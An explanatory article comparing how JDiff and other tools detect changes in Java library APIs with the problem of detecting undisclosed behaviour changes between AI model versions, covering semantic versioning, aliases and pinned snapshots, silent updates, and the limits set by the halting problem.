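# JDiff and the automated comparison of AI model versions

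## Interfaces, behaviour and versions

JDiff is a free tool that compares two published versions of a Java library, a package of ready-made code that other programs use. It produces a web page listing every class, method and field removed, added or changed between the two versions. According to JDiff's *An HTML Report of API Differences*, the comparison covers only the application programming interface (API), the parts of the library that other programs may call, and not what the code does when it runs. A programmer who is about to upgrade therefore has to check separately whether the library still works the same.

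People who build on AI models often face similar upgrades. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A new model may answer a customer's question differently from the previous one, in ways nobody announced. JDiff lists interface changes automatically. Can a similar tool list changes in a model's behaviour?

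### One method, two edits

Java code comes in classes, and a class holds methods: named pieces of code that take some input and usually return a result. Darcy, in *Kinds of Compatibility*, a page on the wiki of the OpenJDK project, uses a class called `Lib` with one method in it:

```java
public double foo(double d) { return d * 2.0; }
```

The method returns twice the number it receives. `double` is Java's name for a number with a fractional part and is unrelated to the doubling. Everything before the opening brace is the method's signature: its visibility (`public`, so any program may call it), the type of result it returns, its name, and the type of its parameter. A signature also includes declarations of any errors that Java requires the programmer to list. The part between the braces is the body. Oracle's *Chapter 13. Binary Compatibility*, part of the official specification of Java,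 uses "signature" more narrowly, leaving out the return type. Anyone comparing releases needs the wider sense, because changing a method's return type can break programs that call it, as changing its name can.

A program that calls the library is a client. Suppose a client contains the line `double r = new Lib().foo(3.0);`, which sets `r` to 6.0. A compiler first translates the client into binary form, where the call becomes a reference to a method named `foo` that takes a `double` and returns a `double`. When the client runs, Java searches the library for a method that matches this reference, a step called linking.

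Now let the maintainer of `Lib` change the return type to `float`, a less precise kind of number:

```java
public float foo(double d) { return (float) (d * 2.0); }
```

`foo` still returns 6.0 for an input of 3.0. But Oracle treats changing a method's return type as deleting the method and adding another. Java therefore finds no `foo` that returns a `double`, and the old client fails with a `NoSuchMethodError`. To fix this, the client's author only has to recompile it, because Java converts the `float` to a `double` automatically. If the maintainer had changed the return type to text, the client's author would also have had to rewrite the line.

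The maintainer could instead leave the signature alone and edit only the body:

```java
public double foo(double d) { return d * 3.0; }
```

The old client still links and runs without an error message, but `r` is now 9.0. Oracle counts a change as compatible with existing compiled clients if they still link, so changing a body never breaks compatibility in this sense. Darcy notes that even replacing the whole body with an instruction to throw an error would be binary compatible. He uses a separate term, behavioural compatibility, for whether a program does the same thing with the same inputs under both versions.

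A structural diff, such as the ones JDiff makes, would show the `float` edit. It automatically compares the declared parts of two versions without running either. To catch the change from 2.0 to 3.0, someone has to do a behavioural comparison by running both versions of `foo` on the same input and looking at the results.

### Breaking changes and version numbers

Both edits are breaking changes. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, uses the term for any modification of a library's interface or behaviour that makes existing client code fail, whether through a compilation error, a crash or an unexpected return value. If the modification leaves every signature unchanged, it is a behavioural breaking change.

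Maintainers try to warn clients through the version number. The dominant convention, semantic versioning, gives every release three numbers, such as 3.1.0. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* lays down when a maintainer has to raise each of them:

- The major number (the 3) goes up when the maintainer makes a change to the API that is incompatible with existing clients.
- The minor number (the 1) goes up when the maintainer adds something new and existing clients can carry on as before.
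- The patch number (the 0) goes up when the release contains only compatible bug fixes.

In the specification's example, a library called Firetruck uses a feature that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of a package called Ladder. Firetruck's author can accept any Ladder release from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. SemVer still advises checking that each upgrade works as advertised. These checks are useful because maintainers frequently violate the convention, according to Chen and colleagues.

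The scheme requires maintainers to declare their public API and never to alter a release once it is published. Even a one-line fix must have a new version number.

The rule about declaring the API is also needed to identify bug fixes. SemVer defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects wrong behaviour, which requires a written description of the right behaviour. If the maintainer of `Lib` had documented `foo` as a method that triples its input, the edit from 2.0 to 3.0 would be a patch, but if they had documented it as doubling its input, the same edit would introduce a bug. The signature is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

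Some of a library's behaviour is not promised in its documentation. Darcy's example is `HashSet`, a standard Java collection whose documentation does not guarantee the order in which its items come out. That order has changed over the years, which would have broken any client that relied on the old order, even though Java's developers had broken no promise. Darcy accepts such changes in a major release of the platform but finds them questionable in a small update. That judgement depends on what users can reasonably expect, which a tool could not determine from the code.

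### What a language model computes

For comparing versions, a language model can be treated as a function from text to text whose body consists of numbers called weights. There are often billions of weights, and they stay fixed after training.

The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities) and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the answer is complete.

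A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at 2 they become roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent. At 0 the formula is undefined, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token.

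Running `foo` on 3.0 gives the same number every time, but a language model at an ordinary temperature can answer the same question differently within a minute. A single difference between the old version's answer and the new version's is therefore no evidence that the versions differ. Setting the temperature to 0 helps where the provider allows it, but OpenAI does not accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cautions that this setting reduces variation within one fixed version but does not guarantee that the provider is still serving that version.

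Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but, according to Anthropic's documentation, is not very good at following instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights towards answers that human raters prefer. If a provider runs post-training again, the model's weights and behaviour change, but clients call it exactly as before.

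Behaviour also depends on the system prompt, which the user may never see. This is a set of standing instructions that the provider or application developer places before the user's message. Because the model computes each probability from all the text so far, editing the system prompt can change every answer without changing the weights.

One probable case involves Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, two weeks apart in late 2025, with a prompt built on ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Higher scores meant that Grok gave the material more credit. On Grok's website, scores ranged from 10 to 92 in the first round, with a mean of 33.2, and from 70 to 75 in the second. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no new version, but on 7 November Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside the company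 about an update to Grok's system prompts. The steady API scores fit that explanation, since a system prompt can differ between a website and an API, but the website could also have switched to different weights.

Compared with `foo`, a language model has a small signature and an enormous body. The signature is the format of the request and the response, and providers try to keep it stable, much as library maintainers do. OpenAI promises in its *API Overview* to avoid breaking changes to the interface whenever it reasonably can, and lists the kinds of change it considers harmless, such as a new optional parameter. This promise covers its model families, such as GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not promise that two versions of a model will behave alike. Customers should expect behaviour to change between versions, and OpenAI advises them to run evals, which are tests they write for their own applications.

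A semantic version number for behaviour would have little basis anyway. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) observe in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers of hosted models define no behavioural specification that a customer could test against. They propose that customers write their own, which might require all output in a certain format to be valid or login code to pass a set of security tests. Without such a specification, nobody can sort a model's changed answers into fixes and faults, just as nobody could for an undocumented `foo`.

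### Names for model versions

A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. Providers tend to call a released version a snapshot. Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google never have access to the weights of the models they use. They send the provider's servers a request that names a model, and the provider decides which version that name refers to.

A pinned version is a name that the provider says will always refer to the same model. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer model. The two can look almost identical. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of an earlier model. That model's pinned versions include a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`.

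The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI put a new snapshot behind `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google replaces the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release of that variant, and promises two weeks' notice by email. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under DeepSeek's name `deepseek-chat`. They examined the public documentation of nine providers and found that all nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names. Five documented names that customers could pin, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for.

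Even a pinned model version keeps less constant than a library release does. Anthropic says that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but that the surrounding systems, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Some changes in behaviour are larger. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 with no change to the API, including routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models handled images and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. The model names stayed the same, although semantic versioning would have required a new patch number.

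OpenAI at least announced the repair. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the provider does not disclose it. Outsiders can detect some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. But none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model behind a name is the one described in its safety documents, so users have to take the provider's word for which model a pinned version is.

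Pinning a version is also temporary. OpenAI tells customers in *Deprecations* that it regularly retires older models, so pinning only delays the need to compare a version with its successor.

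## How JDiff compares two releases

Matthew Doar wrote JDiff as a plug-in for Javadoc, the program that comes with Java and turns the comments in source code into reference pages. To make those pages, Javadoc has to read every declaration in a library. A plug-in, which Java programmers call a doclet, can then do something else with the declarations. According to Doar's user documentation, which Debian distributes, a comparison takes three runs:

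1. JDiff scans the source code of the old release and writes its API to an XML file, a structured text file that other programs can read.
2. JDiff does the same for the new release.
3. JDiff compares the two XML files and writes the differences to a set of web pages.

Even on a 450-megahertz Pentium III, JDiff took only about two minutes to scan each version of Java's core packages and another thirty seconds to generate the report.

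### One class, two releases

Suppose version 1.0 of an invented weather library contains this class:

```java
package weather;

public class Thermometer {
    private double celsius;
    public Thermometer() { }
    public double read() { return celsius; }
    public void reset() { celsius = 0.0; }
    public double toFahrenheit(double c) { return c * 1.8 + 32; }
    public void log(int code) { /* ... */ }
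    public void log(String note) { /* ... */ }
}
```

The two `log` methods are overloaded, meaning that they share a name and Java chooses between them by the type of the argument. For version 2.0 the maintainer edits almost everything:

```java
package weather;

public class Thermometer {
    private double celsius;
    public Thermometer() { }
    public float read() { return (float) celsius; }
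    public void calibrate(double offset) { celsius += offset; }
    public double toFahrenheit(double c) { return c * 2 + 30; }
    public void log(long code) { /* ... */ }
    public void log(Object note) { /* ... */ }
}
```

In the first two runs, JDiff writes an entry for every public or protected element. The entry for `toFahrenheit` looks like this, with the attributes that Android's copy of the JDiff code defines for a method:

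```xml
<method name="toFahrenheit" return="double"
  abstract="false" native="false" synchronized="false"
  static="false" final="false" visibility="public"
  deprecated="not deprecated">
  <param name="c" type="double"/>
</method>
```

The method's XML entry does not include its body. For 20 degrees Celsius, the old method returns 68 and the new one returns 70, but both XML files contain the same entry, so JDiff cannot detect the change by comparing them. Neither file has an entry for the private field `celsius`.

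The third run matches the entries. Doar's comparison code pairs packages by name, then the classes within each package, and then goes through the members of each class (constructors, methods and fields). For each old method, it looks for a new one with the same declaration. If there is none, it counts the methods with that name in each release. `read` occurs once in each, so JDiff pairs the two and reports a changed return type. `log` occurs twice in each, so JDiff cannot determine which new `log` replaced which old one and records two removals and two additions.

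In a second pass, Doar's merging code turns a removed method and an added method into a change if they are the only ones in the lists with that name. If the maintainer had edited only `log(int)`, the report would have listed a change from `int` to `long`. Because the maintainer edited both methods, the pass cannot safely merge any of the entries.

The page for `Thermometer` therefore contains these entries:

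| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Removed methods | `reset()`, `log(int)`, `log(String)` |
| Added methods | `calibrate(double)`, `log(long)`, `log(Object)` |
| Changed methods | `read()`, return type from `double` to `float` |

The new thermometer can still log text, because `log(Object)` accepts text, but someone skimming the first row might conclude that it can't. The help page for Android Developers' JDiff reports warns that unexpected removals and additions are often part of a more complex change like this one.

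Moving a method causes similar confusion. Suppose the maintainer moves `read` from `Thermometer` into a new parent class, `Instrument`. Clients can still call `read` on a thermometer because `Thermometer` inherits it. JDiff detects a simple move and reports that the class now inherits the method, but according to the help page, a report can also show a move as a removal and an addition.

JDiff cannot supply the reason for a change. Maintainers can write explanations into a separate file, and JDiff adds them to the report the next time it runs.

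### Settings that change the result

By default, JDiff compares public elements and protected ones, which are available to classes that extend the library's own. It leaves out private elements and those that only code in the same package can use, so an empty report may only mean that the changes were in code JDiff left out. The user can widen or narrow what JDiff includes, separately for classes and for their members.

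JDiff applies the filter during the scan. If a maintainer makes a public method private, the method is missing from the second XML file, so the report lists it as removed. That description is correct for a client, which can no longer call the method.

The tag filter is less reliable. Maintainers sometimes have to make a method public so that the library's own packages can share it, even though they don't want outsiders to rely on it. They can put a tag such as `@exclude` in the method's comment and tell JDiff to skip everything with that tag. But if they add the tag between two releases, the report will list the method as removed even though it still exists and old clients still work.

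JDiff can also compare the documentation of the two releases, marking the words that the maintainers inserted or deleted. Doar switched this off by default in version 1.0.6, in January 2002, according to the release history in his *JDiff Doclet*. He may have done so because it makes reports larger. On JDiff's home page, a compressed sample report on the small update from Java 1.4.0 to 1.4.1 takes up 13 kilobytes, and a version with documentation changes and statistics takes up 528.

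Turning the option off can hide a change in behaviour. If the comment on `toFahrenheit` had changed from "converts exactly" to "converts approximately", only the documentation comparison would have hinted at the new behaviour. Even with the option on, the report would have missed the change if the maintainer had forgotten to update the comment.

JDiff misses some declared details whatever its settings. For example, it does not track parameter names, and Doar never added support for several features that Java gained in 2004, including enums (types with a fixed list of values).

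### The percentage

JDiff also calculates how much two APIs differ overall:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{added} + \text{removed} + 2 \times \text{changed}}{\text{elements in the old API} + \text{elements in the new API}}$$

A changed element counts twice in the numerator because it appears in both releases and so counts twice in the denominator. If the new API contains nothing from the old one, the result is 100 percent.

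If a library has 15 packages and the maintainers remove 2, add 1 and change 3 of the others, the new release has 14 packages. The formula gives (1 + 2 + 2 × 3) / (15 + 14) = 9/29, or 31 percent. Doar's documentation has a similar example with 17 packages in the new release and a result of 28 percent, but 17 does not fit the other numbers.

JDiff counts each changed package as a fraction rather than as a whole. It calculates this fraction by applying the formula to the members of each class, then to the classes in the package. If each of the 3 changed packages differs by only 10 percent, they contribute 2 × 0.3 instead of 2 × 3, and the total drops from 31 percent to 12 percent.

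When Doar's code scores the members of a class, it counts each change once, not twice as in the formula. `Thermometer` has 6 public members in each release, including the constructor. With 3 removals, 3 additions and 1 change, its score is 7/12, or 58 percent. If `weather` contains one other class and that class is unchanged, the package scores (2 × 7/12) / (2 + 2), or 29 percent.

The confusion over `log` inflates these figures. If JDiff had recognised the edits as two changes, the class would have scored 5/12, or 42 percent. The counting rule can also push the score too low. A class in which every member has changed gets 50 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean that half of it is unchanged.

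Doar reports a difference of about 8 percent between versions 1.2 and 1.3 of standard Java. The figure gives some idea of how much there is to read but is a poor guide to the risk of upgrading, because the formula gives equal weight to adding a method, which nobody has to use, and removing one that thousands of clients call.

### Android's reports

Google publishes JDiff reports for Android, whose API has a numbered level for each version. According to Android Developers' *API Change Statistics*, levels 36 and 37 differ by 7.07 percent, and levels 35 and 36 by 4.64 percent. The figure for the minor release 36.1 is 0.98 percent.

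The 7.07 percent covers 1,750 additions, 1,659 changes and only 8 removals. More than a hundred classes, many of them in the packages for advertising services, have a score of exactly 50 percent, which JDiff gives a class when all its members have changed.

A reader can go from the statistics to a page for each package. Android Developers' *Package android.app* (2026) covers a package with classes for notifications and app screens. It lists 25 added classes and interfaces, 18 changed classes and no removed ones. The changed classes include `Notification` and `AlarmManager`, and a developer whose app uses either can check its page to see which methods are affected.

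These reports can reveal changes that the maintainers did not announce prominently. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) describes going through the report for each new Android version to find changes that do not seem to be covered elsewhere. In this beta, they included a new volume setting for assistants and the removal of a constant for an old fingerprint service. The report also mistakenly attributed many changes to API level 1, the first version of Android, which apparently had not changed.

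CommonsWare called the beta tiny in terms of API changes but warned that quite a lot in it could break apps. One example is a rule that native libraries (code compiled for the device's processor) must be read-only if an app loads them while running. An app can violate this rule without calling any method whose signature has changed.

### JDiff on current Java

*JDiff*, the project's news page, lists the first release on 9 October 2001 and the latest, version 1.1.1, in October 2008. Doar originally called the project JavaDiff but renamed it after Sun, which then owned Java, reminded him that "Java" was a trademark. He later learned that another project already used the name JDiff, so searching for it can turn up unrelated tools.

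The original JDiff does not run on current versions of Java because it was a Javadoc plug-in, and a breaking change to Javadoc's API stopped it from working. *JEP 221* (Gibbons, 2014) proposed a replacement for the plug-in interface, which arrived with Java 9. The developers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, kept the old interface until Java 13, when they removed it as Gibbons had proposed in *Remove support for the "old" doclet API in com.sun.javadoc*.

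Projects that depend on JDiff have had to adapt it themselves. Android keeps its own copy, which it moved to the new plug-in interface in April 2023 (Android, 2023). Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data, needs JDiff's XML files for every release. Fan, in *[JDK11] JDiff Support JDK11*, wrote that JDiff did not support Java 9 or later and that nobody planned to update it. In October 2025 a contributor called zhtttylz submitted a version for Java 17, which Apache Hadoop adopted on 29 December. A team starting today would probably do better with a newer tool.

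The OpenJDK project has built an API comparison tool called apidiff. It can combine source files, compiled files and documentation, because each has drawbacks on its own (Inside.java, 2021). For example, source files mix the API with implementation details, while compiled files contain none of the written documentation.

### Which changes break clients

JDiff lists differences without sorting the harmless ones from the breaking ones. The tools japicmp, Revapi and Roseau are built to make that distinction. Latappy, Degueule and colleagues (2025), in *ROSEAU*, describe two ways in which a changed signature can break a client. A change is source-breaking if the client no longer compiles against the new release, and binary-breaking if a client that is already compiled no longer links to it. Neither implies the other:

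| Change to a method | Recompiling the client | Running the old compiled client |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer removes it | fails | fails |
| It can now throw an error that Java requires callers to handle | fails | links |
| Its return type becomes more specific, such as text instead of any object | works | fails to link |
| The maintainer adds a new ordinary method | works | links |

Which column matters depends on the client. A company that compiles all its own code before each upgrade can tolerate a change that is only binary-breaking, but the same change may break an installed program when someone replaces one of its libraries.

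To sort the changes, Roseau builds a model of each release's API. It identifies a class by its full name and a method by its class, name and parameter types. `log(int)` and `log(long)` are therefore different methods, and Roseau does not need to infer which one replaced the other. An element that is missing from the new model always counts as a breaking change. A new element is harmless unless it is an abstract method, which the library declares without a body and leaves other classes to implement. If an element is in both models, Roseau compares its properties using a fixed set of rules derived from the Java specification.

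The difficult part is deciding what belongs to the API. Latappy and colleagues illustrate this with a change to an internal class. Adapted to the weather library, it looks like this:

```java
abstract class Sensor { }

public abstract class Device extends Sensor {
    protected abstract void start();
}
```

`Sensor` is internal, since without the word `public` only code in the same package can use it. `Device` is public, and a client has written its own version:

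```java
class Barometer extends Device {
    protected void start() { /* ... */ }
}
```

Now the maintainer adds `protected abstract void stop();` to `Sensor`. `Device` inherits the new method, and so does the client's `Barometer`, which has no body for it. The client no longer compiles, although its author never used `Sensor` and may not know it exists. A previously compiled `Barometer` will still link, but it will fail if the library calls `stop` on it.

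A maintainer could easily make this edit believing that it affects only internal code. By default, JDiff leaves `Sensor` out of both XML files. With a wider setting, the report would show `stop` as an ordinary addition. To catch the problem, a tool has to work out all the methods that `Device` inherits, including those from classes that clients cannot see, and then apply the rule for new abstract methods, as Roseau's model does.

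### How accurate the tools are

Latappy and colleagues tested all three tools on 267 small cases. Each case has an invented API element before and after a single change, and a client that uses it. To determine what each change broke, the researchers compiled the client against the new version and tried to link the old compiled client to it. Of the 267 changes, 81 broke only source compatibility, 21 broke only binary compatibility, 79 broke both and 86 broke neither.

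In the following table, precision ($P$) is the share of a tool's warnings that were correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of real breaking changes that the tool found. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only when both are high.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roseau | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Revapi | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| japicmp | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

japicmp had a recall of 0.82, so it missed nearly one breaking change in five, and a clean report from it would have been weaker evidence than one from Roseau or Revapi. These scores don't measure whether a tool recognised the kind of break. The three tools had similar F1 scores on binary-breaking changes, between 0.92 and 0.94. Roseau's advantage came mainly from source-breaking changes, where it scored 0.94, compared with 0.85 for Revapi and 0.79 for japicmp.

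Roseau's developers ran this comparison on a benchmark they had revised, so an independent test might show a smaller lead. The benchmark also has a different mix of changes from a typical release. About two thirds of its changes break something, while additions alone make up more than half of the entries in Android's latest report. A tool that occasionally flags a harmless change as breaking would do so more often on a release like Android's, and its precision would fall.

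One of the revisions fixed a test that had missed a breaking change. The original benchmark, by Jezek and Dietrich, included a library type that clients could combine with any other type, but the new version of the library accepted only numbers. The benchmark's client used the type with whole numbers, so it still compiled and the benchmark recorded the change as harmless. A client that used it with text would have failed. Latappy and colleagues checked all the clients by hand and rewrote those that were too weak to reveal a break.

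Roseau can also read source code directly, whereas japicmp and Revapi need a compiled library. This helps in studying a library's history, because only about half of the Java projects on GitHub can be compiled automatically. Roseau went through all 6,839 edits recorded over fourteen years of Guava, Google's general-purpose Java library, in 13 minutes. The researchers estimate that compiling every version for the other tools would have taken more than five days. Roseau found that one edit from February 2016 introduced 270 breaking changes by removing many overloaded methods.

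Other languages have comparable tools, including cargo-semver-checks for Rust, gorelease for Go, AexPy for Python and the `elm diff` command for Elm. Android checks compatibility with a separate program, Metalava, which compares the current API with the previously released one, according to Android's *Metalava usage by clients*.

Roseau is fast partly because it skips method bodies when it reads source code, so, like JDiff, it would miss the new formula in `toFahrenheit`.

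## What a signature comparison misses in ordinary software

In JDiff's user documentation, Doar writes that if the tool could report changes in how two versions execute, "the Halting Problem would be solved, and our lives would be very different". He is right that no tool can compare the behaviour of every pair of programs, but tools can still find many differences and can prove that some pairs behave identically.

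### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

Suppose a procedure `halts(p, x)` always correctly determined whether a program `p` finishes on an input `x`. A programmer could then write a program `contrary` that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes or stops if it is no. When `contrary` runs on itself, it does the opposite of what `halts` predicted. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

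A perfect comparison of behaviour would provide a way around this result. Take any program `p` and input `x`, and edit the doubling method `foo` like this:

```java
// old version
public double foo(double d) { return d * 2.0; }

// new version
public double foo(double d) { run(p, x); return d * 2.0; }
```

Assume that `run` discards everything `p` produces, including errors. The new `foo` then returns the same results as the old one if `p` finishes on `x`, and never returns if `p` runs forever. A tool that could always tell whether two versions of `foo` behave alike would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist.

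Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it doubles its input, or whether it gives the same results as version 1.0.

In *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning*, Lam, Dietrich and Pearce (2020) propose tools that would calculate a version number from the code. Citing Rice's theorem, they note that such a tool has to approximate. It can be optimistic and miss some breaking changes, which clients then discover for themselves, or pessimistic and raise the major version number for changes that harm almost nobody, until developers start to ignore it.

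Even with the theorem, a single input can show that two particular versions differ, as 3.0 did for the doubling and tripling versions of `foo`. Some pairs can also be proved equivalent. If a maintainer replaces `d * 2.0` with `d + d`, Java rounds the same exact value in both cases, so the two versions agree on every number.

For some methods, a programmer could try every input. A `float` in Java has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, and a computer that checks 100 million of them per second would finish in 43 seconds. A `double` has 64 bits, and checking every value at the same speed would take nearly 6,000 years, so the programmer would need either a proof or a well-chosen sample.

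### A changed default

A small edit in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, greatly changed a client program's results without causing an error. The library's `SVC` class learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) presents a short script that uses `SVC` to sort 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, training on 70 percent of the posts and testing on the rest. The same script's accuracy rose from 0.05, about as good as guessing, with scikit-learn 0.21 to 0.82 with version 0.22.

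The script sets only the `SVC` parameter that fixes the random numbers. It uses default values for the others, including `gamma`, whose default changed from `'auto'` to `'scale'`. Java methods don't have default parameter values, so JDiff didn't need to handle them.

By default, `SVC` calculates how similar two items are from the distance between them. If $x$ and $y$ are the lists of numbers that describe the items, their similarity is

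$$e^{-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2}$$

According to the documentation from scikit-learn, the two settings calculate $\gamma$ as follows, where $n$ is the number of features (the numbers in each list) and $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is the variance of all the values in the training data:

$$\gamma_{\text{auto}} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{scale}} = \frac{1}{n \cdot \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose there are 100,000 features, one for each word, and each post's feature values are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, as is common for text. Two posts with no words in common then have a squared distance of 2. With `'auto'`, $\gamma$ is 0.00001, so even these two posts have a similarity of 0.99998, and `SVC` can barely distinguish any posts. With `'scale'`, the tiny variance of the data cancels out the large number of features, so $\gamma$ is about 1 and the similarity of the two posts drops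 to 0.14.

Scikit-learn's release notes confirm the version number. *Version 0.20* announced that the default value of `gamma` would change in 0.22 "to account better for unscaled features", and that release also displayed a warning when a client relied on the old default. But in *Version 0.22* (2020), the notes on support vector machines, the family that includes `SVC`, don't mention `gamma`. Someone who upgraded from an older release and read only the latest notes could easily have missed the change.

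Montandon and colleagues say that a function's signature stays the same when a default changes. That is true if a signature consists only of names and parameters, but Python declarations also include the defaults. For example, scikit-learn's reference page for `sklearn.svm.SVC` originally gave `gamma='auto'`. Version 0.20 declared a placeholder, `'auto_deprecated'`, which worked like `'auto'` but let the library detect client code that had not set `gamma`. A later version declared `gamma='scale'`.

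A structural diff that recorded only parameter names would have listed `SVC` as changed in 0.22, but only because the class gained an unrelated parameter, `break_ties`. A diff that also recorded defaults would have shown the changed default for `gamma`. Whether a change counts as structural therefore depends on what the interface description includes.

Recording more also produces more entries that don't matter. The tool would have flagged the switch from `'auto'` to `'auto_deprecated'`, which had no effect on results. It would also have flagged a change in the default `n_jobs` from `1` to `None` in every function that uses it, although the two usually mean the same thing. But it would have reported nothing if the maintainers had kept the word `'scale'` and changed the formula behind it.

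Montandon and colleagues found 93 changed defaults in three Python libraries for working with data: 77 in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy. They searched the documentation for notices of such changes, so they would have missed any undocumented ones. They then checked a large collection of public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Of the 194,099 notebooks that used scikit-learn, 35 percent relied on at least one of the changed defaults. The share was 21 percent for pandas and 0.13 percent for NumPy.

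These figures measure how much code is exposed to the changes, not how much its results are affected. The most frequent change in scikit-learn affected `cv`, which controls how the library splits data for testing, and going from three parts to five may shift a score only slightly. But larger changes could also go unnoticed. Montandon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than 14 percent of public notebooks declare which libraries they need, so a person who reruns one may get a new default without knowing it.

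### How often releases break clients

Under semantic versioning, minor and patch releases should not break any client. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Ochoa and colleagues in which 20.1 percent of such upgrades in Maven, the main repository of Java libraries, contained breaking changes.

Zhang and colleagues then counted changes to signatures and changes to behaviour separately. They analysed 546 pairs of versions from 21 popular Java libraries:

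| Kind of upgrade | API methods with a breaking change to the signature | API methods with a behavioural breaking change | Upgrades with at least one of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.38% | 1.10% | 33.83% |
| Minor | 1.04% | 4.06% | 64.42% |

Behavioural breaks were three to four times as common as signature breaks, so even a structural tool that made no mistakes would have missed most of the breaking changes in these libraries. A third of patch releases had at least one break, even though only a small share of methods were affected, because each pair of versions had nearly 3,000 methods on average. Most clients use only a fraction of those methods, so far fewer than a third of patch upgrades would harm any given client.

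The behavioural figures come from the researchers' own tool, Sembid, which sometimes raises false alarms, so the true rates may be lower. But changes in behaviour are also common among the changes that developers announce. Microsoft documented 77 breaking changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its .NET software platform. Lam and colleagues classified 31 of them as changes in behaviour and 19 as removals of a published API.

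Other developers announce much less. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Java libraries by Mostafa and colleagues, who found documentation for only 27.7 percent of the behavioural incompatibilities they detected. A developer whose software uses such libraries could therefore read all the release notes and still miss most of the incompatibilities.

### Running the library's old tests

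Chen and colleagues reviewed 43 approaches to detecting breaking changes and concluded that they are accurate for signatures but have limited coverage of behaviour. The most familiar way to check behaviour is regression testing, in which developers run their existing tests on the new version.

A unit test calls a piece of code with a fixed input and checks the result. A test of the thermometer's `toFahrenheit` method at 20 degrees Celsius would fail on the new release, but a test at 10 degrees would pass, because the old formula ($10 \times 1.8 + 32$) and the new one ($10 \times 2 + 30$) both give 50.

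Real test suites have similar gaps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mostafa's group studied 126 real behavioural breaks and found that existing unit tests could detect only 13. That result probably makes tests look worse than they are, because maintainers usually fix the breaks that tests catch before anyone else encounters them, so the ones that reach users are mostly those the tests missed.

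Zhang and colleagues also approached the question from the other side, by asking what a passing test suite is worth. They ran old unit tests on new versions of 20 widely used Java libraries. From the API methods whose underlying code had changed but whose tests still passed, they picked 500 at random and examined them by hand:

| Why the tests still passed | Share |
|---|---|
| The change was benign, such as a bug fix or a new feature | 36.0% |
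| The tests lacked an input that would have revealed a break | 27.4% |
| The developers had reorganised the code without changing what it does | 19.6% |
| The change did not affect the method's output | 14.6% |
| Only inputs new to this version could trigger the difference | 2.4% |

More than a quarter of these methods had a break that no test had triggered. For example, between versions 4.2 and 4.3 of httpcore, a library for web connections, a developer replaced an `if` with a `while`, and the new code looped forever if a certain character was left over in the input. The unit tests never supplied that character, and the upgrade looked safe because only the minor version number had changed.

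### Running the clients' tests

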